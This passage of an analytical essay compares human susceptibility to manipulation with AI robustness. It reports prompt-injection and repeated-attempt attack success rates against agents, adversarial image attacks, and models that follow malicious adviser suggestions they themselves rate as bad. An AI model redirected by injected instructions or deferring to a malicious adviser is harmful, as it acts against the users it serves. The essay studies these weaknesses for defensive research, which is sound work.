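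In *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, Yu and Opfer (2024) asked 1,000 US adults what they thought the ban or the cream would do, then gave them the gun or skin-cream problem. They found no motivated numeracy when they classified people by political outlook. When they classified people by prior opinion instead, numeracy helped more if the data agreed with that opinion, even for skin cream. Political outlook correlated only weakly with opinions about gun control (.24), so it may have been a poor proxy for them.

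This appears to favour the rival account, but the analysis was unplanned and one result is strange. On the skin-cream problem, people were right 37% of the time when the data agreed with their opinion and 61% when it did not. This is the reverse of the usual bias, so something other than a preference for agreeable data probably affected the answers.

Stagnaro and colleagues tested the same idea with their better sample. People were about 8 points more accurate when the right answer matched their politics, and a further 6 points or so when it matched their prior belief. Both political loyalties and prior beliefs seem to bias people, but in this study neither bias was significantly stronger or weaker in more numerate people.

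Better presentation can still make the problem easier. Yu and Opfer showed some participants the same data as shaded number lines, which make the proportions visible without calculation. Accuracy was 56% with the lines and 43% with the table. The lines helped about as much on the skin cream problem as on the gun control problem, so they seem to have made the arithmetic easier without specifically reducing political bias.

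### Science literacy and polarised beliefs

Surveys of people's beliefs provide separate evidence for the amplification claim. In *Individuals with greater science literacy and education have more polarized beliefs*, Drummond and Fischhoff (2017) analysed data from the General Social Survey, a nationally representative US survey. They looked at six issues and three measures of education: general schooling, science courses and a test of scientific knowledge.

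Liberals and conservatives disagreed more about stem cell research, the Big Bang, human evolution and climate change if they were better educated by at least some of these measures. On evolution, each step towards the conservative end of the scale lowered the odds of agreeing with the scientific consensus, and lowered them by roughly a further 24% among people with a science education. Drummond and Fischhoff found no such pattern for genetically modified food or nanotechnology, which are controversial but have not become part of the wider political conflict.

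This fits the idea that educated people use their knowledge to defend their side. But a survey cannot show how people came to their beliefs, and Drummond and Fischhoff suggest that overconfidence could also explain the result. Educated people may be surer of their opinions, whether or not they know more about the issue, and so take more extreme positions. Earlier studies found the same pattern among people who merely thought they knew a lot about science, which skill at building arguments cannot easily explain. Another possibility is that educated people follow politics more closely and so know better what their side is supposed to think.

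The evidence on climate change is also thin, because that analysis included only 141 people, compared with 2,058 for evolution and the Big Bang. The survey shows that disagreement between opposing groups is often no smaller among more educated people, and on some issues is larger. It does not show that education causes the disagreement, or that educated people are more biased when they judge new evidence.

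### True and false headlines

Experiments on misinformation are closer to manipulation, because some of the material is false and people have to decide whether to believe it. *Susceptibility to online misinformation* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2024) combined the raw data from 31 US experiments in which 11,561 people judged news headlines. It separated discrimination, the ability to tell true headlines from false ones, from response bias, a general tendency to call headlines true or to call them false. A simple accuracy score mixes the two.

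People who did better on the Cognitive Reflection Test, used here to measure analytical thinking, were clearly better at telling true headlines from false ones (a coefficient of 0.66). They were also more inclined to call headlines false. Formal education had no clear effect on how well people told true headlines from false ones, and more educated people were slightly more inclined to call headlines true.

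Democrats and Republicans were both more likely to believe headlines that suited their politics, whether true or false. This tendency was stronger among analytical people (coefficient for the difference 0.16, 95% interval 0.09 to 0.24), which gives the amplification claim some support. Sultan and colleagues call the effect robust but recommend caution because it is small. They also note that studies with large representative samples had failed to find it. According to *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, an earlier study by Batailler and colleagues that also separated discrimination from response bias found no such effect.

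Analytical people are probably still less likely than others to believe a false headline that suits their politics, although their advantage is smaller than with other false headlines. In the usual form of this kind of model, half of their gain in discrimination, or 0.33, goes towards rejecting false headlines, and their general scepticism adds another 0.19, for a total of 0.52. Their extra readiness to believe agreeable headlines reduces this by 0.16 for each unit by which a headline is more agreeable than average.

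The amplification claim is still common despite this. *Susceptibility to digital health misinformation*, a 2026 review, concludes that analytical thinking generally improves people's accuracy, but that greater ability can make them more susceptible when they use it to confirm their identity. The headline experiments support the first conclusion better than the second.

Repetition is a simpler method of persuasion that may deserve more attention. In the six experiments that recorded whether people found a headline familiar, familiarity made them much more likely to call it true (a coefficient of 1.03), without clearly improving their ability to tell true headlines from false ones. Sultan and colleagues cite earlier work that found this effect at different levels of cognitive ability, and they warn that it is easy to exploit online by repeatedly showing people similar headlines.

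## Do averages over people show what a determined attacker could do?

Psychologists who study bias usually write a problem, give it to many people and count how many get it wrong. They don't rewrite the bat-and-ball puzzle after seeing who solved it, and researchers in the misinformation experiments didn't keep adjusting a headline until a particular participant believed it. These studies have no attacker, so they measure how often a typical person fails on material that a researcher chose in advance.

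Security depends on worst-case performance, which an average doesn't measure. A person who solves nine out of ten bias problems has done well on average, but an attacker who knew which problem the person failed would use only that one. Attackers can also approach many people, try again after a failure and learn from what went wrong.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If each attempt on a target independently works with probability p, at least one of k attempts works with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Because p varies between targets, the attack success rate within k attempts is the average of 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ over all targets. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) uses this formula for jailbreaks that submit many random variations of one request.

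To estimate how often repeated attempts succeed, we have to calculate each person's risk before averaging across people. Two groups could each fall for a single scam message 5% of the time. In one group, everybody has a 5% chance of falling for each message, so 25 messages will catch about 72% of them. In the other, one person in 20 falls for every message and the rest never do, so the attacker catches only 5% however many messages they send. A study that sent each person one message could not distinguish the groups. For a given average p, any differences between targets make repeated attempts on the same target less productive.

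Such differences do not protect an organisation if an attacker needs only one victim. If 5% of staff fall for a message and an attacker sends it to 100 independent recipients, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. If exactly five of the 100 always fall for it and the others never do, the attacker is certain to succeed. The calculation assumes that recipients don't help each other, and in a real company the first person to report the message might save the rest. Still, a 5% failure rate that would look like good judgement in a psychology experiment gives an employer very little protection when one password is enough.

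Reporting success within a fixed number of attempts has its own drawback, because it doesn't show how many attempts each success took. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, imagine one model that complies with a harmful request immediately and another that refuses nine times and complies on the tenth. Both have an attack success rate of 100% within ten attempts, although the second took ten times the effort. Cryptographers and other security engineers avoid this problem by estimating a "work factor", the computing effort an attacker needs to break a system, but psychologists have no comparable figure for people.

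### An AI agent under repeated attack

Tests of AI agents show how far real failures depart from the simple case in which every attack attempt is equally likely to succeed. Anthropic reported results by number of attempts in the 2026 system card (a document on a model's abilities and safety tests) for its model Claude Opus 4.6. In one test, the model operated a computer through its graphical interface while an automated attacker tried to redirect it with prompt injections. The attacker, the security firm Gray Swan's tool Shade, could refine its attack over up to 200 attempts.

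When Opus 4.6 had time to reason before acting and no additional safeguards, 17.8% of single attacks on it succeeded. Within 200 attempts, the attacker achieved 78.6% of its goals at least once. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the attacker would have achieved about 98% of its goals within 20 attempts and practically all of them within 200. The attacker could also learn as it went, which should have raised its success rate further.

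The likely explanation is that successful attacks were concentrated in some scenarios, while almost every attack failed in others. All the 200-attempt rates in Anthropic's table for this test are multiples of one fourteenth, so there were probably 14 goals, three of which the attacker never achieved. With so few goals, the 95% interval around 78.6% would run from roughly 52% to 92%.

A larger test of agents that use a web browser had a similar result. Anthropic's attacker made ten attempts in each of 389 scenarios. With time to reason, the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, failed on 6.4% of attempts and at least once in 18.8% of scenarios. If every attempt had been independent and equally likely to succeed, it would have failed at least once in about 48% of scenarios. In the scenarios where it did fail, it failed on roughly a third of the attempts.

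The AI news site The Decoder reported another set of figures for Opus 4.5, from a Gray Swan benchmark of prompt injections:

| Attempts allowed | Measured success rate | Expected if all attempts were independent and equally likely to work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

The measured rate stays fairly close to the expected rate for the first ten attempts, then drops far below it. We would expect this if the targets differ in difficulty, because early attempts succeed against the easy ones and the remaining attempts go to the hard ones.

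Failures concentrated in certain scenarios are reassuring for someone who faces a fixed scenario, since it may be one of the resistant ones, but much less so if the attacker can choose the scenario. Opus 4.6 never failed in Anthropic's tests of prompt injection during coding, even with 200 attempts per goal, so a sensible attacker would target its use of a graphical interface instead. An average over the two settings would not accurately describe the risk in either.

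How two models compare can depend on how many attempts the attacker gets. In the computer-use test, a single attempt succeeded 28.0% of the time against Opus 4.5 and 17.8% against the newer Opus 4.6. With 200 attempts, at least one succeeded 78.6% of the time against both models, so the test showed no improvement against a persistent attacker.

The attacker's skill also matters. In an earlier version of the computer-use test, Opus 4.5 had a 0% failure rate when it had time to reason. Anthropic and Gray Swan then built a version with a stronger attacker, and the same model failed on 78.6% of goals within 200 attempts. The earlier perfect score mainly reflected the first attacker's limits. Anthropic warns that fixed collections of known attacks can also create "a false sense of security", because a model may resist them and still be vulnerable to new ones.

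Anthropic expects agents to fail less often in ordinary use than in these tests, because the scenarios were simplified, the agent could always find the planted instructions, and the attacker was optimised against Claude. Additional safeguards reduced the rates for Opus 4.6 to 9.7% for one attempt and 57.1% within 200, and later models do better still on some tests, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

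### How well people detect lies

Most studies of bias leave out deception, but psychologists have tested whether people can tell when somebody is lying. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined research from 206 documents in which 24,483 people judged whether strangers were lying. The judges had no training or equipment, and no time to investigate. They were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing, since half the statements were usually lies.

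People recognised 61% of true statements but only 47% of lies, because they were inclined to believe what they heard. Being more suspicious does not solve this, because in studies where people caught more lies, they also tended to reject more truths (a correlation of −.53 between the two accuracy rates). Bond and DePaulo conclude that the studies differed mostly in how suspicious people were, and little in how well they could tell lies from truths.

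Average accuracy also varied little from one group of judges to another. Bond and DePaulo estimate that, after allowing for chance, the standard deviation between studies is about 4.5 percentage points, which puts the average accuracy of roughly two thirds of studies between 50% and 59%. In one of the largest studies, 161 people made 10,304 judgements and were right 54.3% of the time. So there is little sign that any group reliably detects lies, though individuals within a group may differ more than the group averages do.

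The results are consistent with people in general being easy to deceive, but they come from average judges facing average liars. The 4,435 people whose statements were judged were not chosen for their skill at deceiving others, and many of their lies were trivial. Pressure does not make such people expert liars, since Bond and DePaulo found that people look more deceptive when they are motivated to be believed. A professional fraudster, by contrast, has had years to discard stories that fail and can pick the victims most likely to believe the rest.

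In another respect, the experiments may make people look more gullible than they are. The 54% figure measures the unaided judgement of people who had to decide from a brief encounter with a stranger. Outside the laboratory, someone who doubts a story can phone the bank, ask a colleague or wait a day.

### Attacks optimised against people

A few researchers have used computers to search for inputs that mislead people. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) first trained a small neural network to predict people's choices, using data from ordinary versions of a task. They then trained a second program, the adversary, to manipulate that network's choices, and finally tested the adversary on real people. Training the adversary on people from the start would have been impractical, because it needs a very large number of practice rounds and people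 respond slowly.

In the first task, participants repeatedly chose between a square on the left and a square on the right, and a smiley or sad face showed whether they had won a reward. The adversary aimed to make them prefer one side. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each side over the task, so it could not simply put more rewards on the target side. Instead, it mainly placed rewards on the target side when the person was likely to choose that side, and used up the other side's rewards when the person was unlikely to choose it.

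The 157 participants chose the target side on 70% of trials, compared with the 50% one might expect from equal numbers of rewards. The network trained to imitate people chose it 76.4% of the time, so the adversary was somewhat less effective against real people than against the model. Its effectiveness also depended on which learner it was trained against. When Dezfouli and colleagues trained another adversary against Q-learning, a standard algorithm for learning from rewards, and ran it on the imitation network, the network chose the target side only 58.1% of the time.

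A second task tested self-control. Participants had to press a key when they saw a common symbol and hold back when they saw a rare one, which appeared in 10% of the 350 trials. The adversary controlled only the timing of the rare symbols and received no information about how the current participant was doing. The 139 people who faced it made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. That is almost a quarter more, but only about two extra errors in 350 trials.

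The third task looks most like a confidence trick. In each of ten rounds, a participant received 20 units of money and could invest any part of it with a partner. The experimenters tripled the investment, and the partner decided how much to pay back. One adversary, trained to earn as much as possible, played the partner against 209 people. It repaid generously at first, cut repayments sharply once people trusted it and repaid nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a partner that repaid random amounts. Another adversary, trained to leave both sides with equal earnings, played against 155 people and narrowed the earnings gap between the two sides, so the same method can also steer people towards fair outcomes.

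Only the trust game clearly involves exploitation, in the sense of making people act against their own aims, because the adversary's extra profit came from their trust. In the first task, people who preferred the target side were mostly following the rewards they could see. Still, the results show that a program can learn to steer people without anyone telling it which human weaknesses to look for.

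### Altered images

Other experiments borrow a method from attacks on image classifiers. An attacker with full access to a network can calculate how each pixel affects the output, then change many pixels slightly in the most damaging direction. Nobody can do this for a human brain. But an image that fools several networks often fools another one that the attacker has never seen. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) therefore tested whether such images also affect people.

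Researchers optimised image alterations to fool ten networks at once, after adding a layer that blurred images roughly as the human eye does. Thirty-eight people then saw each picture for about 63 milliseconds, followed by distracting patterns, and had to choose between two labels, such as cat and dog. No pixel changed by more than 32 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. People could notice alterations of this size, but with unlimited time they would still recognise the animal. For comparison, participants also saw pictures with only the alteration turned upside down, which adds just as much noise but no longer lines up with the picture in the way that fools the networks.

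Several of the same researchers later published *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), which reports results for an experiment of this design, also with 38 people. The alterations raised the error rate by about 4 to 9 percentage points (95% interval) compared with the upside-down version. In a variant without a time limit, 50 people confused cats and dogs 13.5% of the time with the alterations and 8.9% with the control images. Veerabadran and colleagues concede that the alterations may have caused some of this effect by hiding useful parts of the picture.

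They therefore ran three more experiments, each with about 390 people, using smaller changes and no time limit. Participants saw two almost identical versions of a picture and chose the one that looked more like, for example, a cat. In the most carefully controlled of these experiments, the picture showed something else, such as an omelette. The researchers had altered one version to shift networks towards one wrong label, and the other to shift them towards a different wrong label. Participants favoured the version altered towards the label they were asked about, which rules out the possibility that they were simply choosing the clearer picture.

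The effect was reliable but small. When no pixel changed by more than two steps, people made the predicted choice on 52% of trials, where chance is 50%. A neural network not used to create the alterations did so on 85.3%. Across all the sizes tested, up to 16 steps, people were about 6 percentage points above chance. They also made few mistakes when naming what was in an altered picture. The alterations influenced a forced choice between near-identical images, a much weaker effect than making someone see an omelette as a cat.

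An earlier study, *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, examined several kinds of images designed to fool networks. It found that people agreed with the networks only weakly, and that agreement varied greatly between participants and images. Some participants seemed to be guessing from superficial features such as colour. Once the researchers controlled for the choice of images and the labels on offer, agreement fell to near chance. The later experiments used subtler alterations and tighter controls, so they are good evidence that an effect exists, but neither study shows that it is large.

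### Why human worst-case robustness is unmeasured

The researchers designed the alterations to fool networks, so people were affected only to the extent that the effect carried over. The gap between 52% and 85.3% may therefore overstate how much more robust people are than networks. The first task in Dezfouli and colleagues' study showed that an attack tailored to one kind of learner can lose most of its effect on another. An attacker who could optimise directly against human vision might do much better, though nobody knows by how much.

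The image experiments allowed only small changes to pixels, and the adversaries in the decision tasks controlled only rewards, repayments or the order of symbols. No attacker in these studies could invent a story, impersonate a friend or spend months learning about one person, so each result is a lower limit on how vulnerable people are to the best possible attack. Opus 4.5's perfect score was likewise weak evidence of what a stronger attacker would achieve.

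A full search is hardly possible with people. A tester would need to try thousands of inputs on the same person, who would get tired, become suspicious and remember earlier attempts. Using a different person each time avoids that problem but reveals less about any individual's weak points. The most informative attacks would try to take people's savings or recruit them into a cult, and no ethics committee would allow that. Records of real fraud cannot replace these experiments, because they seldom show how many people the criminals approached, or what else might have worked on those who refused.

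Under the same conditions, average results make people look more robust than they would be against a determined attacker, because the worst input is at least as damaging as a typical one. Troy Hunt, the security expert, had an excellent record over the years, but an attack succeeded one morning when he was jet-lagged.

The effect on the claim that intelligence gives people little protection is less clear. Two groups that make equally many mistakes on a fixed problem could differ greatly in how long they resist a persistent manipulator. A clear difference on one attempt could also disappear over repeated attempts, as it had by 200 for the two Claude models. Studies that found no link between intelligence and myside bias therefore cannot show that intelligence is useless against a persistent manipulator. Nor can studies that found a benefit on other tasks show that the benefit would last under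 repeated attempts.

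## Where do people and trained models differ in ways that matter?

Measurements of how easily people of different ability can be fooled, however accurate, apply to AI only if models resemble people in the relevant respects. The argument's fourth premise is that they do. But models differ from people in several ways that affect how easily someone can exploit them, and some of these differences make models easier to exploit while others make them harder.

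### Retries, copies and automated search

People grow suspicious after a failed attack, but a model normally starts each conversation with no memory of the last one, so an attacker can try a thousand times without the failures making the model harder to fool. The company running the model can still keep records and block an account that sends hundreds of suspicious requests. But if the developer has published the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine how it responds), attackers can run their own copy unobserved.

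Copies of a model also share its flaws. Suppose again that a scam message fools 5% of targets. If an attacker sends it to 100 independent employees, it almost certainly fools at least one. If 100 copies of a model all respond identically, the message fools either all of them or none, so an untested message has only a 5% chance of any success. But the attacker can try messages on one copy until one works and then use it on the other 99, which isn't possible with independent employees.

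Different models can share flaws too. FAR.AI's essay *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* describes an opponent its researchers trained to beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program. With no further training, this opponent also won about 3% of its games against two other strong programs, which is more than human professionals manage. After only a few games of trial and error, a Go player on the team adapted the strategy and frequently beat one of those programs.

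Attackers can also automate the search for flaws. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, explains how in his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. Developers train a network by calculating how a small change to each weight would affect its errors, then shifting all the weights in the direction that reduces errors. The attacks on image classifiers described earlier use the same calculation to change the pixels in the direction that increases errors. In Carlini's example, a network identified a picture of a cat with 88% confidence. After an alteration that people could hardly see, it labelled the picture guacamole with 99% confidence. This method doesn't work on ordinary software, so people have to look for its bugs one by one.

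Defenders can run the same search before attackers do, but in image recognition this has helped them little. Carlini took a defence published at a leading security conference and changed one character in the code its inventors had used to test it. The defended network classified 92% of ordinary pictures correctly, but after this change its accuracy under attack fell to 5%. By his count, researchers had written over 9,000 papers on the problem in ten years, and progress on a standard test had stalled after 2020.

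Attacks on language models are harder to search for than attacks on image models, because an attacker cannot alter a word slightly the way they can alter a pixel. It is also hard to write a formula for how close a model is to a harmful output, such as dangerous instructions. Carlini accepts that text may be easier to defend than images because it allows far fewer variations, but he worries that defenders will be unable to tell whether they have succeeded.

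Nobody can calculate attacks on a brain directly, so researchers compute altered pictures against networks and test them on people. The alterations that Veerabadran and colleagues computed against ordinary networks had only small effects on people. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, a 2024 forum essay, describes a stronger result by Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo. They first trained networks to resist small alterations, which seems to make networks respond to pictures more as people do, and then computed larger alterations against those networks. These changed how people classified pictures shown for up to 0.8 seconds, although they were about a quarter as large as the typical difference between two photographs. Random alterations of the same size had no effect. So an automated search can find flaws in human vision too, if the attacker has a network that imitates it well enough.

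### Training and repair

Defenders can train a model against attacks more easily than they can train people. A company that wants its staff to recognise phishing has to train each person separately and can show them only so many practice emails, and what one employee learns from a mistake does little for the others. A developer can train a model on an enormous number of attacks, then fix a flaw in every copy it controls. However, anyone who downloaded the old weights can keep using the unrepaired version, and training on known attacks may not protect against a new kind.

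### How far the human correlations reach

Many of the bias studies tested university students, whose narrow spread of ability makes correlations look smaller. Statisticians call this range restriction. *Direct Selection*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, illustrates it with data on 668 people who took both the SAT and the ACT, two US college admissions tests. Their scores correlated at .66. Among those who scored above 1200 on the SAT, whose scores were about half as spread out, the correlation was .43.

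To see why this happens, suppose that ability and resistance to some bias correlate at .50 in the whole population. Ability then accounts for .50², or 25%, of the variance in resistance, and other factors account for 75%. In a group whose ability is half as spread out, ability contributes a quarter as much variance, because variance is the square of the spread (the standard deviation). Ability now contributes 6.25 instead of 25, while the other factors still contribute 75. Its share falls to 6.25 / 81.25, or 7.7%, and the correlation falls to the square root of that, about .28.

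RDocumentation's *rangeCorrection* gives the standard formula for working back from the restricted sample to the population:

R = rS / (s√(1 − r² + r²S²/s²))

Here r is the correlation in the sample and s is the standard deviation of ability there, while R and S are the same quantities in the population. Stanovich and West's correlations of .20 to .35 between intelligence and reasoning would rise to about .38 to .60 in the population if their samples had half the normal spread of ability. Half the normal spread is a severe restriction, matching that of the high scorers in the SAT example, and Stanovich and West say that intelligence and rationality can still differ substantially after such corrections. Some studies of myside bias found a correlation of zero, which the formula leaves unchanged. It would raise a correlation of .05 only to about .10.

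Models range from systems that can barely write a sentence to systems that outperform experts. If the formula applied to models, and capability were four times as spread out among them as among people, a correlation of .50 would become .92, and capability would almost determine robustness.

This would be an extrapolation rather than a correction. A researcher who corrects a student sample estimates what the study would have found with other people included, and those people exist and could be tested. *Direct Selection* notes that the method assumes a straight-line relationship, with equal scatter around the line, throughout the target population. Human data cannot show whether the line continues, flattens or turns downwards at levels of capability that no person has. Benchmark scores and IQs may not even be on the same scale. Even with a correlation of .92, the most capable models could still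 fail against a determined attacker.

The wider range does mean that any benefit of capability should be easier to detect among models than among students.

### Why people and models get fooled

People often become less vigilant because of loyalty, emotion or tiredness. Cognition and Culture's *Epistemic vigilance… and epistemic recklessness* describes a group of believers who do not welcome dissenters, and lists inattention among the standard explanations for lapses in vigilance. A model does not get tired, and it has no friends to lose by changing its mind. Its weaknesses come from gaps in its training and from being rewarded for doing what people ask.

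*Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) tested six recent models on three tasks: finding a safe download among malicious websites, choosing the best of several online listings that included a scam, and picking the code change that fixed a security flaw. Without advice, each model's average success rate was between 67% and 74%. When another model acting as an adviser made malicious suggestions, success rates fell by an average of 41 percentage points.

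Yet when Robinson and colleagues asked the models to rate the suggested action from −1 to 1, the models gave malicious suggestions an average of −0.47 and helpful ones 0.54. The researchers conclude that the models could tell good advice from bad but trusted the adviser too readily, perhaps because developers had trained them to satisfy users.

A model's performance without advice was not clearly related to its performance under malicious advice. The correlation was .28 across the 18 combinations of model and task (p = .25), but with so few results, the 95% interval would run from about −.2 to .7. The six models' averages without advice were also within about seven points of each other, so range restriction is a problem here too.

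Other experiments show the same gap between what models can detect and what they act on. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), models recognised fabricated statistics in isolation but trusted them in a conversation between sources that disagreed. In *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (2025), Wu, Liu and colleagues told models who was recommending a product and what that person would earn from it. In these simple scenarios, models without extended reasoning discounted self-interested advice much as people do (a correlation above .9). But when the material was 300 real sponsored advertisements from YouTube videos, the models' judgements correlated only weakly with those of an ideal reasoner (below .2). Drawing the models' attention to intentions and incentives helped considerably.

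This closely resembles Stanovich's account of people who can set a bias aside but do not notice that they need to. It supports the fourth premise as a description of how targets fail. But people and models fail for different reasons, and a developer can change what training rewards far more easily than anyone can change a person's loyalties. That favours the defender in the long run, even though the tendency of today's models to please favours the attacker.

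*AI agents are sensitive to nudges* reports that AI agents differ systematically from people when choices come with nudges such as defaults or recommendations. Some models decided without gathering any information, while others paid heavily to uncover far too much.

### Did evolution train people against deceit?

The argument from humans treats people as capable but undefended, which may be wrong. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) claim in *Epistemic Vigilance* that people have mental mechanisms "targeted at the risk of being misinformed by others". People benefit enormously from what others tell them, but are sometimes misled by those who gain from it. If listeners had no protection, communication would often do them more harm than good, and it would be hard to explain why people rely on it so much. Sperber and colleagues infer that vigilance probably evolved alongside the ability to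 communicate.

Experiments by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert seem to show that people automatically believe a statement before they examine it. Participants read sentences about words in the Hopi language, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. When distracted during the signal, participants tended to remember false sentences as true. Sperber and colleagues reply that participants had no reason to care what a Monishna is. Other researchers used statements whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", and did not find automatic belief.

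Hugo Mercier, one of Sperber's co-authors, argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much less gullible than their reputation suggests. According to a description from the Social Science Research Council, he holds that virtually all attempts at mass persuasion fail. Fraud can still succeed, because a scam that fails with nearly everyone can make money from the few people it deceives. The evolutionary argument also implies little about the worst case, since it requires only that trust benefit people on average. And evolution could prepare people only for the kinds of deceit their ancestors encountered, not for newer kinds such as fake login pages.

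If people have an evolved defence, FAR.AI's point about cults supports the argument's conclusion more strongly, because a system as intelligent as a person but without that defence should be easier to exploit than people are.

But the first premise becomes harder to support. All people have the defence of vigilance, so comparing more and less intelligent people cannot show how intelligence would affect a target without it. Vigilance may already stop most of the deceptions that intelligence would otherwise stop, so intelligence may add little protection in people.

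Human vigilance developed without anyone designing it and, if Sperber and colleagues are right, it did so because being deceived harmed people. Something similar could happen to models. An agent rewarded for completing tasks on a web full of misleading pages has to learn not to be misled. Its developers might regard this as ordinary capability training, but it would also make the agent harder to deceive.

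### Could a capable target reason its way out?

One reply to the analogy is that manipulation works mainly on quick, intuitive judgements, but a target can also stop and think. Explicit reasoning has helped people in situations unlike anything their ancestors faced, so a system that reasons better should be better at detecting manipulation.

This assumes that the target starts to reason when it needs to, and that the attacker cannot also mislead the reasoning. Troy Hunt did think about the empty password box, but came up with an innocent explanation. Intuition and reasoning can check each other, but wanting a particular conclusion can bias both in the same direction. Some wrong arguments may also be extremely persuasive, and a powerful search could find them even if human manipulators seldom do. Wu and colleagues found that reasoning models were somewhat less reliable than others at discounting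 biased advice, so more reasoning does not necessarily make a model harder to mislead.

Robinson and colleagues tested a way to force the check, using a program that queries the model three separate times. One query extracts the action the adviser wants, another has the model rate that action without seeing the adviser's words, and the last gets the model's own choice. When the adviser's and the model's choices differ, the program follows the adviser only if it estimates that the adviser's usefulness is higher than the model's skill. This recovered 36 of the 41 points lost to malicious advice, compared with 18 for a warning that the advice might be manipulative.

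The larger recovery is weaker evidence of the models' judgement than it seems. The program starts with a trust of 0.50 in the adviser, and its formula would raise this to only about 0.57 after a suggestion with the average rating for helpful advice. A typical model's estimated skill was about 0.7, so the program would still keep the model's own choice. Two of the three tasks involved just one decision, so trust had no later rounds in which to rise. The program also removed 17 of the 20 points that models had gained from helpful advice, leaving them about where they had been with no adviser. Ignoring everyone reliably protects an assistant from manipulation but makes it much less useful.

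### Could a capable system repair itself?

People cannot rewrite the parts of their brains that make them too trusting, but a capable AI system might be able to look for its own flaws and retrain itself to remove them. FAR.AI accepted this possibility in 2023.

Such a system would first have to get through a period, which FAR.AI compares to childhood, when it is vulnerable but can't yet repair its flaws. Developers could protect it during that period by training it on an isolated network or restricting who can use it. Later, it would have to find its flaws faster than attackers who also have capable AI. FAR.AI thinks it is natural to expect the balance between attack and defense to stay fixed, so that the systems of 2040 resist the attacks of 2020 but not necessarily those of 2040.

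It also matters whether a trained model's flaws can be repaired at all. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* quotes a 2018 exchange between the AI alignment researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano. Yudkowsky expected training by gradient descent to leave odd flaws that a powerful intelligence could find, and thought that no feasible amount of computing power alone would remove them. Christiano guessed that classifying every slightly altered picture correctly takes a larger network than classifying most of them correctly, but that adversarial training would probably work with enough capacity and data. If Christiano is right, greater capability at least makes repair possible. The essay tentatively counts the results of Gaziv and colleagues in his favour, although those results concern images and not language.

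The system would also need a reliable way to check whether a repair had worked. FAR.AI cites a 2017 paper by Papernot and colleagues in which adversarial training made networks appear robust because the usual gradient-based attacks failed, but attacks developed on a different network still worked. A system that tested itself only with the usual attacks would have passed its own tests while remaining vulnerable. If it learned from real attacks instead, attackers would gain some influence over its training data.

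Even successful self-repair would be consistent with the argument's conclusion, because self-repair is targeted work on defence. The AI would do that work, perhaps without being asked, but developers would still have to let it retrain itself, which carries other risks.

### What experiments on models can check

Researchers can give models of different sizes the same training, erase all memory of an attack and repeat the attack thousands of times, none of which they can do with people. They can therefore test what each difference between people and models predicts.

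| Difference from people | Side it favours | What experiments should find |
|---|---|---|
| Models may not remember failed attacks | Attacker | Success keeps rising with more attempts, unless something outside the model blocks repeat attackers |
| Copies share flaws, and so do some different models | Attacker, until developers repair the flaw | An attack developed on one model often works on others, especially closely related ones |
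| Attackers can search for flaws automatically | Attacker, especially with access to the weights | Attacks computed from the weights work more often than attacks through conversation alone, even on large models |
| Developers can train on huge numbers of attacks | Defender | Training lowers the success rate of unfamiliar attacks as well as familiar ones |
| Capability varies much more among models | Defender, if the human trend continues | With equal defensive training, more capable models resist better |
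| Errors come from training, not from loyalty or fatigue | Defender in the long run | Changing what training rewards makes models harder to fool without making them ignore good advice |
| Capable systems may be able to repair themselves | Defender | As models improve, they fix their flaws faster than equally capable attackers find new ones |

The outcome also depends on how quickly robustness improves compared with capability, so FAR.AI proposed measuring both as models grow. If no one works specifically on defence, the argument from humans implies that the gap between the two will persist or widen, while the opposing view is that it will close.

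## Do more capable models resist attack better?

The most direct test of whether capability alone makes models more robust is to attack models that differ only in size and haven't been trained to resist attacks. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) came close to this in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*.

### Models that differ mainly in size

Ten of the models came from Pythia, a family of research models that share a design and were trained on the same text. The smallest has 7.6 million parameters, or weights, and the largest has 11.6 billion. The others came from Qwen2.5, a stronger and more recent family, and range from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. Larger models in a family generally do better on benchmarks, though size is not the same as capability.

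Howe and colleagues trained copies of these models to do six classification tasks. Two were ordinary language tasks, spotting spam and deciding whether a film review was positive. Two used people's judgements of which chatbot replies were more helpful or less harmful. The last two were more like puzzles, such as deciding whether the first word of a text was longer than the second. An attacking program then added a short string to each text and kept changing it to push the model towards the wrong answer. The string did not change the right answer, since a positive film review is still positive with meaningless text at the end. An attack counted as a success only if the model had classified the original text correctly, so a weak model's ordinary mistakes were not counted as successful attacks.

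On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest, although neither had been trained to resist it. On the word-length task, larger Pythia models were no harder to fool than smaller ones. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. For Qwen2.5, size seemed to help on film reviews and on judging harm, but not on spam.

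A model can evidently get much better at a task on typical inputs without getting any better on the worst ones. On the word-length task, accuracy on unaltered inputs rose from 87.6% for the smallest Pythia model to 96.0% for the largest, but robustness did not improve at all. The spam and film review results alone would suggest that larger models become more robust when they also become better at the task. The smallest model already classified 98% of unaltered messages correctly on the spam task, so a larger one had little left to learn, while accuracy on unaltered film reviews rose from 86.1% for the smallest model to 95.5% for the largest.

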